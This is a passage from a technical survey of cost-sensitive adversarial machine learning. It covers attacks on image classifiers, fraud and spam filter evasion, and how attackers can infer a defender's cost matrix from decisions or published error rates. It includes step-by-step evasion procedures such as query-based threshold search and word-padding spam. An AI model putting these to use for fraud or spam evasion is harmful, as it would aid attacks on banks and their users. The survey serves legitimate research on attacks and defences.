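Hartnett and colleagues attacked a ResNeXt-101 network that other researchers had trained on altered images to make it harder to fool. They attacked each of the 50,000 test images in three ways, using ten rounds of pixel changes each time. The first attack aimed at a random wrong class, the second at the wrong class with the highest cost, and the third was the maxi-min attack. They calculated the average cost per image and the accuracy for both prediction rules.

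| Attack | Cost, minimum-cost prediction | Accuracy | Cost, maximum-probability prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 61.2% | 6.47 | 68.3% |
| Random targets | 2.94 | 41.4% | 8.44 | 57.0% |
| Costliest targets | 2.98 | 41.0% | 8.45 | 56.9% |
| Maxi-min | 3.50 | 49.2% | 13.94 | 60.1% |

The maxi-min attack caused fewer mistakes than the targeted attacks, so it would rank as the weakest of the three on accuracy alone, but it raised the average cost more. Against minimum-cost prediction, it raised the cost by 47%, compared with 24% for random targets. Against maximum-probability prediction, it more than doubled the cost, while random targets raised it by 30%.

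Choosing the highest-cost target instead of a random one made almost no difference. The costs of 2.94 and 2.98 differ by less than the 0.08 margin of error on each. Part of the reason is that nine out of ten classes are insensitive, so a random target for a sensitive image is usually an insensitive class, which is the highest-cost mistake. Even if every attack succeeded, random targets would have an average cost of about 19.3, not far below the 24.5 for the highest-cost targets. The other reason is that these networks resist targeted attacks well, as the low measured costs show.

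The attack is designed around minimum-cost prediction but does most harm to a defender who ignores costs, probably because of the 2% figure above. For an image of a sensitive class, the attack drives the probability of the sensitive classes down towards 2%. Maximum-probability prediction then picks an insensitive class, at a cost of 200. Minimum-cost prediction often still picks a sensitive class, because it weighs the small probability of a mistake by its high cost. An attacker's knowledge of the matrix can therefore harm a defender who doesn't use the matrix to make predictions.

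### Other networks, calibration and longer attacks

Hartnett and colleagues then tested the same altered images on two other networks. The table gives the average costs with no attack and with the maxi-min attack.

| Network | Minimum-cost prediction | Maximum-probability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (the network attacked) | 2.38 → 3.50 | 6.47 → 13.94 |
| ResNet-152 Denoise | 2.68 → 3.66 | 7.22 → 11.68 |
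| ResNet-152 Baseline | 2.91 → 3.99 | 7.73 → 12.03 |

Against minimum-cost prediction, the attack added about 1.0 to the cost on the first new network and 1.1 on the second, almost as much as on the original. Against maximum-probability prediction, it added about 40% less than on the original network but still did far more damage than the targeted attacks. The same research group had trained all three networks on altered images, so they may have been more alike than networks from unrelated developers.

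The next experiment was on calibration. A network produces a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number T before this conversion, and a T above 1 makes the network less confident. Hartnett and colleagues found that T = 1.124 worked best for ResNeXt-101, and reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 5.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The defender can use this correction to make better decisions, and the attacker can use it to prepare better attacks.

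They treated these choices as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender can choose either prediction rule and can calibrate or not, which gives four options. The attacker has three attacks with or without calibration, which gives six. These are the costs for minimum-cost prediction against the maxi-min attack:

| | Attacker does not calibrate | Attacker calibrates |
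|---|---|---|
| **Defender does not calibrate** | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| **Defender calibrates** | 3.38 | 3.39 |

The calibrated maxi-min attack is the attacker's best option whatever the defender does. The defender's best reply is calibrated minimum-cost prediction, which results in a cost of 3.39. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Against random targets, however, calibration raised the defender's cost from 2.94 to 3.21. Hartnett and colleagues warn that a different matrix or a stronger attack could change the result.

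Attack strength affected the results. A smaller test on 10,000 images ran the attacks for up to 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and most of the improvement came in the first 100 or 200. With more rounds, attacks aimed at the costliest targets did better than attacks aimed at random targets in every comparison. Against minimum-cost prediction, the maxi-min attack became weaker relative to the targeted attacks. This is what the theory predicts, since more rounds bring a targeted attack closer to its goal. Against maximum-probability prediction, the maxi-min attack was still much stronger. The margins of error were wide because long attacks took too much computing time to run on more images.

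### What knowledge of the matrix was worth

An attacker can choose random targets without knowing the cost matrix but needs it for the maxi-min attack. The costs of the two attacks differ by 3.50 − 2.94 = 0.56 per image against minimum-cost prediction and by 13.94 − 8.44 = 5.50 against maximum-probability prediction, but this difference may not equal the value of knowing the matrix.

This is only a rough measure, because the two attacks differ in method as well as in knowledge. One pushes an image towards a single class, and the other towards a point where uncertainty has a high cost under the matrix. Attacks with random targets and attacks with the costliest targets use the same method and differ only in knowledge, and the difference between their results was only 0.04. The same experiment therefore gives very different estimates of the value of knowing the matrix, depending on which attacks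 one compares.

A better test would run the maxi-min attack with the wrong matrix. For example, an attacker who knows nothing about the costs could set the cost of every error to 1. The expected cost of each prediction is then one minus its probability, so the attack makes the model as unsure as possible. Some of the damage done by the maxi-min attack with the true matrix might come from this general uncertainty and not from the costs. Hartnett and colleagues did not run such a test, and no one appears to have since published a test with a wrong or unknown matrix. Later work on defences, such as *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, also starts from a given matrix.

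The choice of matrix also affects the answer. Hartnett and colleagues picked its values because they seemed plausible, and shuffled the classes so that similar ones would not end up in the same group. In real applications, serious mistakes often involve classes that look different. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that attacks that accept any wrong label mostly cause confusion within the same broad category, and cause no more mistakes between categories than leaving the image unaltered. An attacker who ignores severity might therefore do little serious harm in such a system, so knowing the costs would be more valuable than it was on ImageNet.

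However, an attacker who aims for severe mistakes has to accept fewer mistakes overall, as with the maxi-min attack. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) tested three kinds of attack using photographs of 1,010 classes of living things, arranged in a family tree with eight levels. It measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree one has to go to find a common ancestor of the true and predicted classes, so the tree serves as a cost matrix that anyone can look up. The attack that aimed at close relatives lowered accuracy most. The attack that tried to move an image to a different branch caused the most severe mistakes but succeeded least often.

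### Costs that the attacker chooses

So far, the cost of a mistake has depended only on the true class and the predicted class. In payment fraud, it also depends on the amount, as in Elkan's card payment example. The fraudster chooses that amount, so even without access to the bank's system, they know how much the bank could lose by approving the payment.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build their attacks around this variation. They point out that a fraudulent payment of $2,000 can be much more profitable than one of $200, although most research treats all successful attacks as equally important. Their attacker receives a gain g(x) from a successful attack, pays a manipulation cost c(x, x′) to change the input from x to x′, and goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ:

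g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

This is the same as giving the attacker a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each input. With τ = $50, a fraudster would spend up to $150 on disguising a $200 payment and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 payment. The gain g(x) belongs to the attacker, so it isn't part of the defender's cost matrix. It matches the defender's cost only if the bank loses exactly what the fraudster receives.

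Kireev and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 card transactions, with the transaction amount as the attacker's gain. The attacker could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, which was roughly the price of a card on US darknet markets. The attacker could see the model's score for any input. At each step, the attack made the single change that improved the score most per dollar. Its average success rate across three kinds of model was 45% with a budget of $10 and 56% with a budget equal to the transaction amount. With fixed budgets, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

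The models in these tests flagged a transaction when its score was above one half, whatever the amount. With minimum-cost prediction and Elkan's figures, a bank would refuse a $200 payment once the fraud probability reached about 0.098, and a $2,000 payment at about 0.029. A fraudster who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 therefore has to keep the estimated fraud probability below a threshold less than a third as high. The thresholds also depend on the bank's profit from legitimate payments and the cost of annoying a customer, so the fraudster can't calculate them from the amount alone.

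Kireev and colleagues also tested an attacker who could change the transaction amount, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Against undefended models, this made little difference to the attacker's success or profit, as expected when each extra dollar cost as much as it brought in. A fraudster with a stolen card doesn't normally pay more to make a larger transaction, so the test gives little indication of how much such a fraudster could gain by choosing the amount.

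Kireev and colleagues also trained some models on attacks with the same budget for every input and others on attacks whose budget depended on the attacker's gain. On a set of home loan applications, where the gain was the size of the loan, equal-budget training gave little protection against attackers who wanted profit, and some settings increased their profit. Training with gain-dependent budgets helped against both these attackers and those with the same budget for every input. But it requires the defender to estimate what each attack is worth to the attacker, which the attacker can do more easily.

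Game-theoretic models also let the defender's losses depend on the attack. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from a missed attack, and that amount varies with the attack chosen. The loss from a false alarm is fixed. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) allows any relationship between the attack and the payoffs, and includes several types of attacker. A defender who doesn't know which type it faces is unsure of its own losses, so the attacker can know more than the defender about the loss from a missed attack.

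## Recovering the matrix from decisions and published figures

An attacker who doesn't have the cost matrix can try to work it out from the classifier's decisions or from error rates that the defender publishes. Both methods work only if the costs influenced the decisions, and they recover only the ratios between the costs.

### Two classes: finding where the decisions switch

Inverse decision theory is the study of how to infer someone's costs from their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell gave the first statistical analysis of it. They wanted to learn human preferences, and their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The same mathematics applies to an attacker who watches a classifier's decisions.

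They begin by reducing any two-class matrix C to a matrix C′ with one unknown. In C′, a false positive costs c, a false negative costs 1 − c and correct answers cost nothing, where c is the cost threshold. For every decision rule,

average cost under C = a × (average cost under C′) + b

The number b is the average cost the defender would bear even without making any errors, and a sets the scale. Neither depends on the rule, so neither affects which rule is best, and an observer can't learn either one from any number of decisions. The two earlier matrices with a c of 0.1 have different values of a: 10 when the error costs are 1 and 9, and 10,000 when they are 1,000 and 9,000.

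To estimate c, the observer calculates q(x), the probability that the true answer is positive, for each input x. A decision-maker who minimises expected cost says yes when q(x) is at least c, so c is the point where the decisions switch from no to yes. If a bank approves a payment with a fraud probability of 0.08 and blocks one with a probability of 0.13, its threshold lies between those values, which means a missed fraud costs it between 6.7 and 11.5 times as much as a blocked legitimate payment.

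The number of decisions the observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. Let ε be the precision the observer wants, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and p_c the density of cases around c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of c, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

observed decisions. The proof requires one observed case just below the threshold and one just above it, both within ε of c. Each observation has a probability of at least p_c · ε of landing in the strip below, and the same for the strip above. The chance that all m observations miss a given strip is therefore at most e^(−m · p_c · ε), and the formula keeps this below δ/2.

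Suppose the probabilities have a uniform density between 0 and 1, so that p_c = 1. For a precision of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires 369 observations. The main factor in the formula, 1/(p_c · ε), is 100, and that many observations bring the nearest case on each side to about 0.01 from the threshold on average. No method can do much better in general, because with 28 or fewer observations every method has more than a 5% chance of failure on some problem with the same density near the threshold. Many more observations are needed if cases near the threshold are rare, as in fraud detection, where most payments have a fraud probability close to zero. With a density of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 7,400.

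An attacker who can choose the inputs needs far fewer decisions. They first submit an input with a probability of 0.5, and the decision shows which half of the range contains the threshold c. They then submit an input from the middle of that half, and each further query halves the range again. Seven queries narrow it to a width of 1/128, or about 0.008, however few ordinary cases fall near c.

Both the 100 passive observations and the seven chosen queries depend on the attacker knowing the probability of every input, which requires a copy of the model or a good substitute. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an observer rarely knows these probabilities in practice and would have to estimate them from data.

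Knowing c to within 0.01 can also leave the cost ratio very uncertain. If c is 0.1, the range from 0.09 to 0.11 corresponds to cost ratios between 8.1 and 10.1. If c is 0.02, the range from 0.01 to 0.03 corresponds to ratios between 32 and 99. The ratio is therefore hardest to estimate when one mistake is much worse than the other, although three more chosen queries would make the range for c eight times narrower.

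### Why certain cases give nothing away

A traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease should go free, whatever the relative costs of quarantine and infection. Since everyone would make the same decision, an observer learns nothing about anyone's costs from it. If a traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on those costs.

Laidlaw and Russell turn this example into a proof. Suppose q(x) is always 0 or 1. A decision-maker with a threshold of 0.3 and one with a threshold of 0.7 both say no when q(x) is 0 and yes when it is 1. Their records are identical, so no method can tell them apart, and an estimate close to one threshold is far from the other. For any method and any precision finer than 0.25, there is a threshold that the method fails to estimate to that precision at least half the time, even with unlimited data.

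Naive Bayes filters come close to this situation, because their probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1. An attacker who only watches such a filter may wait a long time for an informative case, but an attacker with a copy can create such cases by altering a message until the filter's probability is close to the suspected threshold.

### Deciders who fall short of the best rule

A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, they can replace q(x) with the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements. Under a mild technical condition, the sample size stays the same.

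If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, they have to infer both that and c from the same decisions. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a precision of 0.01, the factor is 10,000 instead of 100. The number also rises with the complexity of the rules the doctor might be following. Laidlaw and Russell prove that some problems need a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε².

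Estimation can fail altogether when the observer knows only that the decisions are close to optimal. Near the threshold, both decisions have almost the same expected cost, so a doctor who uses a slightly wrong threshold loses little. The same record of decisions can be optimal for a threshold of 0.45 and nearly optimal for one of 0.55.

An attacker with a copy of the bank's model can compute the same probabilities as the bank's system, including the effects of any evidence the system ignores. An attacker with only a surrogate model has to allow for differences between the surrogate and the real model, which makes it much harder to estimate c precisely.

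When a defender's costs differ between groups of cases, Laidlaw and Russell split the decisions by group and estimate a threshold for each. They propose this as a fairness test, for example to check whether a doctor applies the same costs to patients with and without insurance. An attacker could do the same to a bank whose threshold depends on the payment amount. With ten bands of amounts and a uniform density in each, the earlier guarantee would require 369 observations per band, or 3,690 in total.

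An observer can narrow down the costs even without the probabilities. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies a decision-maker who gathers evidence one piece at a time, incurring a cost for each, before stopping to decide. The observer sees only the true answer and the final decision, not the evidence or its accuracy. This resembles the position of an attacker who knows the true class of their own inputs but does not have the model. The observer recovers a set of costs that fit the decisions rather than a single value. The set shrinks as the observer watches the same decision-maker in more environments with different costs. A classifier that uses one cost matrix everywhere provides only one environment, so the set is likely to stay wide.

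### Many classes: from borders to rows

With more than two classes, the attacker has to find the borders between cells, the regions of the probability triangle that get the same label. On the border between classes A and B, the two predictions have equal expected cost:

Σ_k [C(A,k) − C(B,k)] · p(k|x) = 0

The numbers in square brackets are row A of the matrix minus row B. Multiplying them all by the same positive number does not move the border. An attacker who finds the border therefore knows the difference between the two rows up to an unknown scale.

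Where cells share a meeting point, the scales are no longer independent. Suppose an attacker queries the three-class hospital system from earlier and finds these borders:

- between classes 1 and 2: p1 = p2
- between classes 1 and 3: p3 = 0.3·p1 + 0.2·p2
- between classes 2 and 3: p3 = 0.2·p1 + 0.3·p2

With unknown scales s, t and u, the row differences are:

- row 1 − row 2 = s · (−1, 1, 0)
- row 1 − row 3 = t · (−0.3, −0.2, 1)
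- row 2 − row 3 = u · (−0.2, −0.3, 1)

Subtracting row 2 − row 3 from row 1 − row 3 must give row 1 − row 2. Comparing the last entries gives t = u, and comparing the others gives s = 0.1·t. One free number remains, so the attacker can set t = 10, which gives s = 1. If correct predictions have zero cost, the row differences then determine the whole matrix up to scale. For example, row 1 − row 3 is (−3, −2, 10). Since C(1,1) = 0, C(3,1) must be 3, and since C(3,3) = 0, C(1,3) must be 10.

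The assumption about correct predictions is necessary. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness*, point out that adding the same list of numbers, one for each true class, to every row of the matrix leaves many-class decisions unchanged, just as rescaling does. A hospital that spends $5,000 on every patient with a tumour, whatever the prediction, would make the same predictions if it left this expense out of its matrix.

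If correct predictions have costs, the attacker's method recovers C(A,B) − C(B,B), the extra cost of the mistake over the right answer. A cost-maximising attacker needs exactly this quantity because they can change the prediction but not the true class, so it measures the damage they do.

Each point on a border gives the attacker one equation. Three classes have five free ratios, so five points are enough if two lie on each of two borders and one lies on the third, away from where all three meet. At seven queries per point, that takes 35 queries. A thousand classes with no structure would need 998,999 points and about seven million queries. But the matrix that Hartnett and colleagues used for ImageNet has only three free ratios once the attacker knows how the classes are grouped. Three points could then be enough, which would take about 30 queries at ten per point. Using ten queries instead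 of seven locates each point more precisely, which helps because the threshold between an insensitive and a sensitive class is only 5/205, or about 0.024. All these counts assume that the attacker knows the model's probabilities and can build an input with any probabilities they choose.

Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, give a general procedure for this kind of calculation. They study how to design payments that make a forecaster report honestly, and payments work like costs with the sign reversed. Given a division of the triangle into cells, they write one set of equations for each border, with an unknown scale of at least 1. They then use a linear program, a standard method for solving equations and inequalities of this kind, to find scales that satisfy all the equations. Any solution gives a payment table that produces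 the cells, and if there is no solution, no such table exists.

An attacker could use this procedure to test whether a classifier uses minimum-cost prediction. The procedure takes exact borders as input, but borders estimated from queries contain small errors. The equations may then have no exact solution, and the attacker would have to look for the closest fit.

### Cells that do not touch

If two cells don't touch, the attacker may be unable to relate the scales to each other. Borgwardt and Frongillo illustrate the geometry with a forecast of sun, rain or snow. In one of their diagrams, the rain cell separates the sun and snow cells inside the triangle. The sun and snow cells share a border only outside the triangle, where one of the probabilities would be negative.

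This gap can keep an attacker from learning which mistake is worst. The table shows two cost matrices for a classifier whose class 2 lies between classes 1 and 3.

| Prediction | True class | Cost in matrix P | Cost in matrix Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under both matrices, the classifier predicts class 1 when p1 is above p2 + 3·p3, class 3 when p3 is above 3·p1 + p2, and class 2 otherwise. The largest cost in matrix P is for predicting class 3 when the truth is class 1, while in matrix Q it is for predicting class 1 when the truth is class 3. An attacker could query every possible input and still not know which of these two mistakes is worse for the defender.

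A classifier may never predict some of its classes. When correct answers are free and errors are costly, every class has a cell around its own corner of the triangle, but there may be no inputs whose probabilities fall in that cell. Suppose the hospital's model never gives class 3 a probability above 0.1, and the hospital labels a scan with probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.1) as class 1. Predicting class 1 must then cost no more than predicting class 3, so missing class 3 costs at most nine times as much as a false alarm. This gives the attacker an upper limit but no lower limit. The border between classes 1 and 2 doesn't help, because missing class 3 costs the same under both predictions and cancels out.

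*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), another work on honest reporting, recommends removing any answer that another answer always matches or beats. An attacker can partly do this if no input, altered or not, leads to class 3. They can then ignore row 3, which contains the costs of predicting class 3. They still need column 3, which contains the costs of missing class 3, and the decisions give only limits on those costs.

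### What confuses the inference

A cut-off on a classifier's score gives the right cost ratio only if the score is a true probability. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, so that it has enough examples of fraud to learn from. The bank blocks payments that score above 0.2. An attacker who treats the score as a true probability would conclude that a missed fraud costs 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much as a false alarm.

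But suppose only 1% of real payments are fraudulent. A score of 0.2 means the odds of fraud are 1 to 4 in the training data, where both classes were equally common. Among real payments with that score, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 396, so the true probability of fraud at the cut-off is about 0.25%. If the bank chose this cut-off to minimise its real costs, a missed fraud costs 396 times as much as a false alarm.

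| True share of fraud (base rate) | Cost ratio implied by a cut-off of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 1% | 396 |
| 0.1% | 3,996 |

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan derive the same effect for two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with equal spread. The decision boundary lies at

(ln(C_FP/C_FN) − ln(π/(1 − π))) / Δ

where π is the base rate and Δ is the distance between the averages of the two classes. The boundary depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. A cost ratio of 396 with a base rate of 1% therefore gives exactly the same boundary as a ratio of 4 with a base rate of 50%.

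Medical data often raise this problem. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan apply their method to 76 gastrointestinal lesions, 55 of which needed removal. If a clinic where only 10% of lesions need removal used a model trained on such a sample, with a cut-off of 0.5, the cut-off would suggest that the two errors are equally bad. But the clinic's decisions would be consistent with treating a missed case as about 24 times as bad as an unnecessary removal.

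The attacker also has to guess whether the defender knew about the mismatch. A bank that trusted its scores and loses four times as much from a missed fraud as from a false alarm would also choose a threshold of 0.2. Its decisions would look like those of a bank with a ratio of 396, even though its true ratio is 4. This makes no difference to a fraudster who only wants to get past the system, but a cost-maximising attacker who inferred 396 would overestimate the relative harm of a missed fraud by a factor of 99.

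Poor calibration has a similar effect. Suppose the score is overconfident and temperature scaling with T = 2, which halves the log-odds, gives the correct probabilities. A score of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, then corresponds to true odds of 1 to 3, so the implied cost ratio is 3 instead of 9. With the T of 1.124 that Hartnett and colleagues measured for their main network, the implied ratio would be about 7.1.

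A cut-off can also have nothing to do with costs. A fraud team that has the staff to check 200 payments a day may set its cut-off to produce 200 alerts a day. If it hires more people, the cut-off falls, and an observer would wrongly conclude that missed fraud had become more expensive. Deliberately masking decisions or abstaining on difficult inputs can also mislead the observer.

### Finding a cheap evasion without the matrix

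An attacker who only wants to get a bad item through doesn't need to recover the cost matrix. Lowd and Meek set out this problem in 2005 for an attacker who can submit any input and see whether the classifier labels it malicious. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and knows the manipulation cost of every change. The attacker then tries to find an accepted input with the lowest possible manipulation cost in a reasonable number of queries, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole boundary.

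They study linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any value, the attack works like this:

1. Start from the blocked input and copy features from the accepted one, one at a time, until the label changes. The last feature copied must have some weight.
2. Adjust that feature until the input sits almost exactly on the boundary.
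3. Change each of the other features in turn until the label flips, which gives its weight relative to the starting feature.
4. Return to the original malicious input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of manipulation cost.

The attacker can get a result as close to the lowest possible cost as they like with a manageable number of queries. The calculation doesn't use the cost matrix, because any influence the matrix had is already in the threshold.

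Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But an attacker with partial knowledge of the classifier can still get spam past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They start from a legitimate email, which differs from the desired spam in many words, and undo any change to the spam that the filter doesn't require. They also replace pairs of changes with a single one where they can, and continue until neither step improves the email further.

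Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could use either 23,000 English words or a list of 1,000. In successful runs, the typical number of changed words was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the list. The cost was within 17% of the minimum more than half the time and never more than 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. The attack couldn't start in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, because no exchange of words between the bodies of the two emails changed the label in a useful way.

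These filters had no cost matrix, because Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate email. The attack still worked. It took many more queries than the seven needed to find c, because this attacker started without the model's weights. The results are old and come from simple filters, and Lowd and Meek said their method was easy to analyse but not designed to save queries.

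Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query does the attacker much more harm when the system flags it as bad, because it can lead to a suspended account or a blocked address. An attacker searching for c therefore has to consider the number of flagged queries as well as the total. If the threshold is 0.1, a search that halves the range each time gets several queries flagged at the start. An attacker who instead begins near zero and moves up in steps of 0.01 uses about ten queries, but only the last one is flagged. Whether either search is worthwhile depends on how the attacker would use the answer.

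### Cost ratios from published error rates

Some defenders publish how often their classifier makes mistakes. An outsider who knows enough about these error rates can estimate the cost ratio without querying the classifier.

The useful figures are the true-positive rate, the share of positives that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the two rates at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. The defender's choice of threshold determines one point on this curve, called the operating point.

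With base rate π and no cost for correct answers, the average cost per case is

π · C_FN · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · C_FP · FPR

Suppose the defender lowers the threshold slightly. Catching more positives saves π · C_FN for each unit of increase in the true-positive rate, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − π) · C_FP for each unit of increase in the false-positive rate. At the best operating point, the savings and the extra costs are equal, so the slope of the curve is

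slope = (1 − π) · C_FP / (π · C_FN)

Rearranging gives the cost ratio:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / (π · slope)

If the ROC curve's slope at the operating point is 2 and the base rate is 1%, a missed positive costs 0.99/(0.01 × 2) = 49.5 times as much as a false alarm. If the base rate is really 0.5%, the ratio is 99.5. The outsider therefore needs a good estimate of the base rate, as does an attacker working from a cut-off. But the slope doesn't depend on calibration, because stretching the scores without changing their order leaves the ROC curve the same.

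Defenders are more likely to publish one operating point than a whole curve. One point doesn't determine the slope, but it does limit it if the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, as it does when the classifier ranks cases by their true probability. The slope is then at most that of the line from the bottom left corner to the operating point, and at least that of the line from the operating point to the top right corner. If a company reports a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the slope is between 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and 0.8/0.1 = 8. With a base rate of 1%, the cost ratio is between about 12 and 446.

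An outsider can get a single estimate of the cost ratio by assuming that the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. The slope at this point is then about 1.6 and the cost ratio is about 62. The published figures don't show whether this assumption is right or whether the company chose its threshold by weighing costs.

### Two disclosure laws

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires many online services to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Small companies are mostly exempt. For automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It must also cover user complaints and how often the service reversed its decisions.

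The Article doesn't define the rate of error or require separate true-positive and false-positive rates. An attacker can infer very little about costs from a single overall error rate. If 1% of posts are harmful, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones makes mistakes on 10.1% of all posts. One that catches only 50% and wrongly flags 9.7% also has an overall error rate of about 10.1%.

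Reversed decisions are not enough to recover the cost ratio. They include some of the posts a service wrongly removed, but not the harmful posts it missed. They also pool all removals, while the ratio has to be inferred from the borderline ones. A service might be right about 98% of everything it removes but only 60% of the posts that barely cross its threshold.

Under 26 USC 6103(b)(2), the US tax authority need not disclose its standards for selecting returns for audit, or the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment, collection or enforcement. This rule appears to cover a cut-off for audit scores and a cost matrix used to help set that cut-off.

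Taxpayers still find out whether the authority audits their own return. Someone who files once a year gets one observation a year, far too few to estimate a threshold. A tax preparer with thousands of clients sees many more decisions, but to infer a cost ratio from them, the preparer would also need a good estimate of how suspicious each return looked to the authority.

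## Choosing an attack under partial knowledge

An attacker who has not recovered the cost matrix must still decide whether and how to attack. The best choice depends on which matrices the attacker considers possible, how likely each one is, and how much a failed attack would harm the attacker.

### An illustration with three possible thresholds

This hypothetical example uses log thresholds of 1.70, 3.92 and 6.22 from the filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested. They correspond to penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email. A spammer has a copy of the filter's model but doesn't know which penalty the filter's owner chose, and considers the three equally likely. The spam message has log odds of 8, and each added word lowers them by 0.5. The spammer's payoff is 20 if the message is delivered and 0 if it is blocked, minus 1 for each added word.

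To get under the threshold of 1.70, the spammer has to lower the log odds by 6.30, which takes 13 words. A threshold of 3.92 takes 9 words, and one of 6.22 takes 4. Any other number of added words costs more than necessary, so the spammer has four options worth comparing:

| Words added | Chance of delivery | Expected payoff if success pays 20 | Expected payoff if success pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
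| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| 9 | 2/3 | 4.33 | −2.33 |
| 13 | 1 | 7 | −3 |

If a successful message is worth 20, a spammer who doesn't know the threshold does best by using 13 words, for a payoff of 7. A spammer who knows the threshold gets 16, 11 or 7 depending on which it is, or 11.33 on average. Knowing the threshold is therefore worth 4.33 a message. Both spammers' messages always get through, so the gain comes entirely from using fewer words.

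If success is worth 10, the blind spammer does best not to attack. An informed spammer would add 4 words against the threshold of 6.22 for a net gain of 6, add 9 words against 3.92 for a net gain of 1, and not attack against 1.70. The average gain is 2.33, which is again the value of the information. The blind spammer forgoes an attack that an informed spammer would make two times out of three.

The same calculation works for other payoffs. The blind spammer does not attack when the payoff is below 12, adds 4 words when it is between 12 and 13.5, and adds 13 words when it is higher. Adding 9 words is never the best blind choice. The value of the information is zero up to a payoff of 4, rises to 4.33 at a payoff of 13.5, and remains 4.33 for higher payoffs.

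The spammer can identify the filter's threshold with at most two queries. The first is a test message with log odds of 6. If the filter delivers it, the threshold is 6.22. If not, a second one with log odds of 3.5 shows which of the other two thresholds the filter uses. When success is worth 20, the first query alone raises the expected payoff from 7 to 10. If the filter blocks the first message, the second query raises the expected payoff from 7 to 9. The threshold is the same for every message, so a spammer with 1,000 messages to send can expect to gain about 4,333 from the queries.

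### Expected payoff, worst case and the value of information

Let u(a, M) be the attacker's payoff from attack a when the defender's matrix is M, and let π(M) be the probability that the attacker gives to M. An attacker who maximises expected payoff chooses the attack with the largest

Σ_M π(M) · u(a, M)

An inaccurate prior π can lead the attacker to choose a worse attack. In the example with a payoff of 20, adding 9 words has a higher expected payoff than adding 13 if the probability of the strictest threshold is below 20%. Suppose the spammer gives that threshold a probability of 10% and the other two 45% each. The spammer adds 9 words and expects to earn 9. If the three thresholds are actually equally likely, the average payoff is only 4.33, less than the 7 that adding 13 words would have earned.

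An attacker with no probabilities can look at the worst case instead. Given a set S of possible matrices, this attacker chooses the attack with the largest

min_{M in S} u(a, M)

In the example, this rule also recommends adding 13 words when success is worth 20 and not attacking when it is worth 10. Its weakness is that one far-fetched candidate can determine the choice. If the spammer adds a penalty of 2 to the set, the log threshold could be as low as 0.41, which takes 16 words to pass, and the guaranteed payoff falls from 7 to 4. A spammer who gave this candidate a probability of 1% and maximised expected payoff would still add 13 words.

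A third rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to what an informed attacker would have gained. When success is worth 10, not attacking can leave the spammer 6 short, but adding 4 words never leaves them more than 5 short. The spammer would therefore add 4 words under this rule, but not under the other two.

The value of information is the difference between choosing after learning the matrix and choosing before:

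Σ_M π(M) · max_a u(a, M) − max_a Σ_M π(M) · u(a, M)

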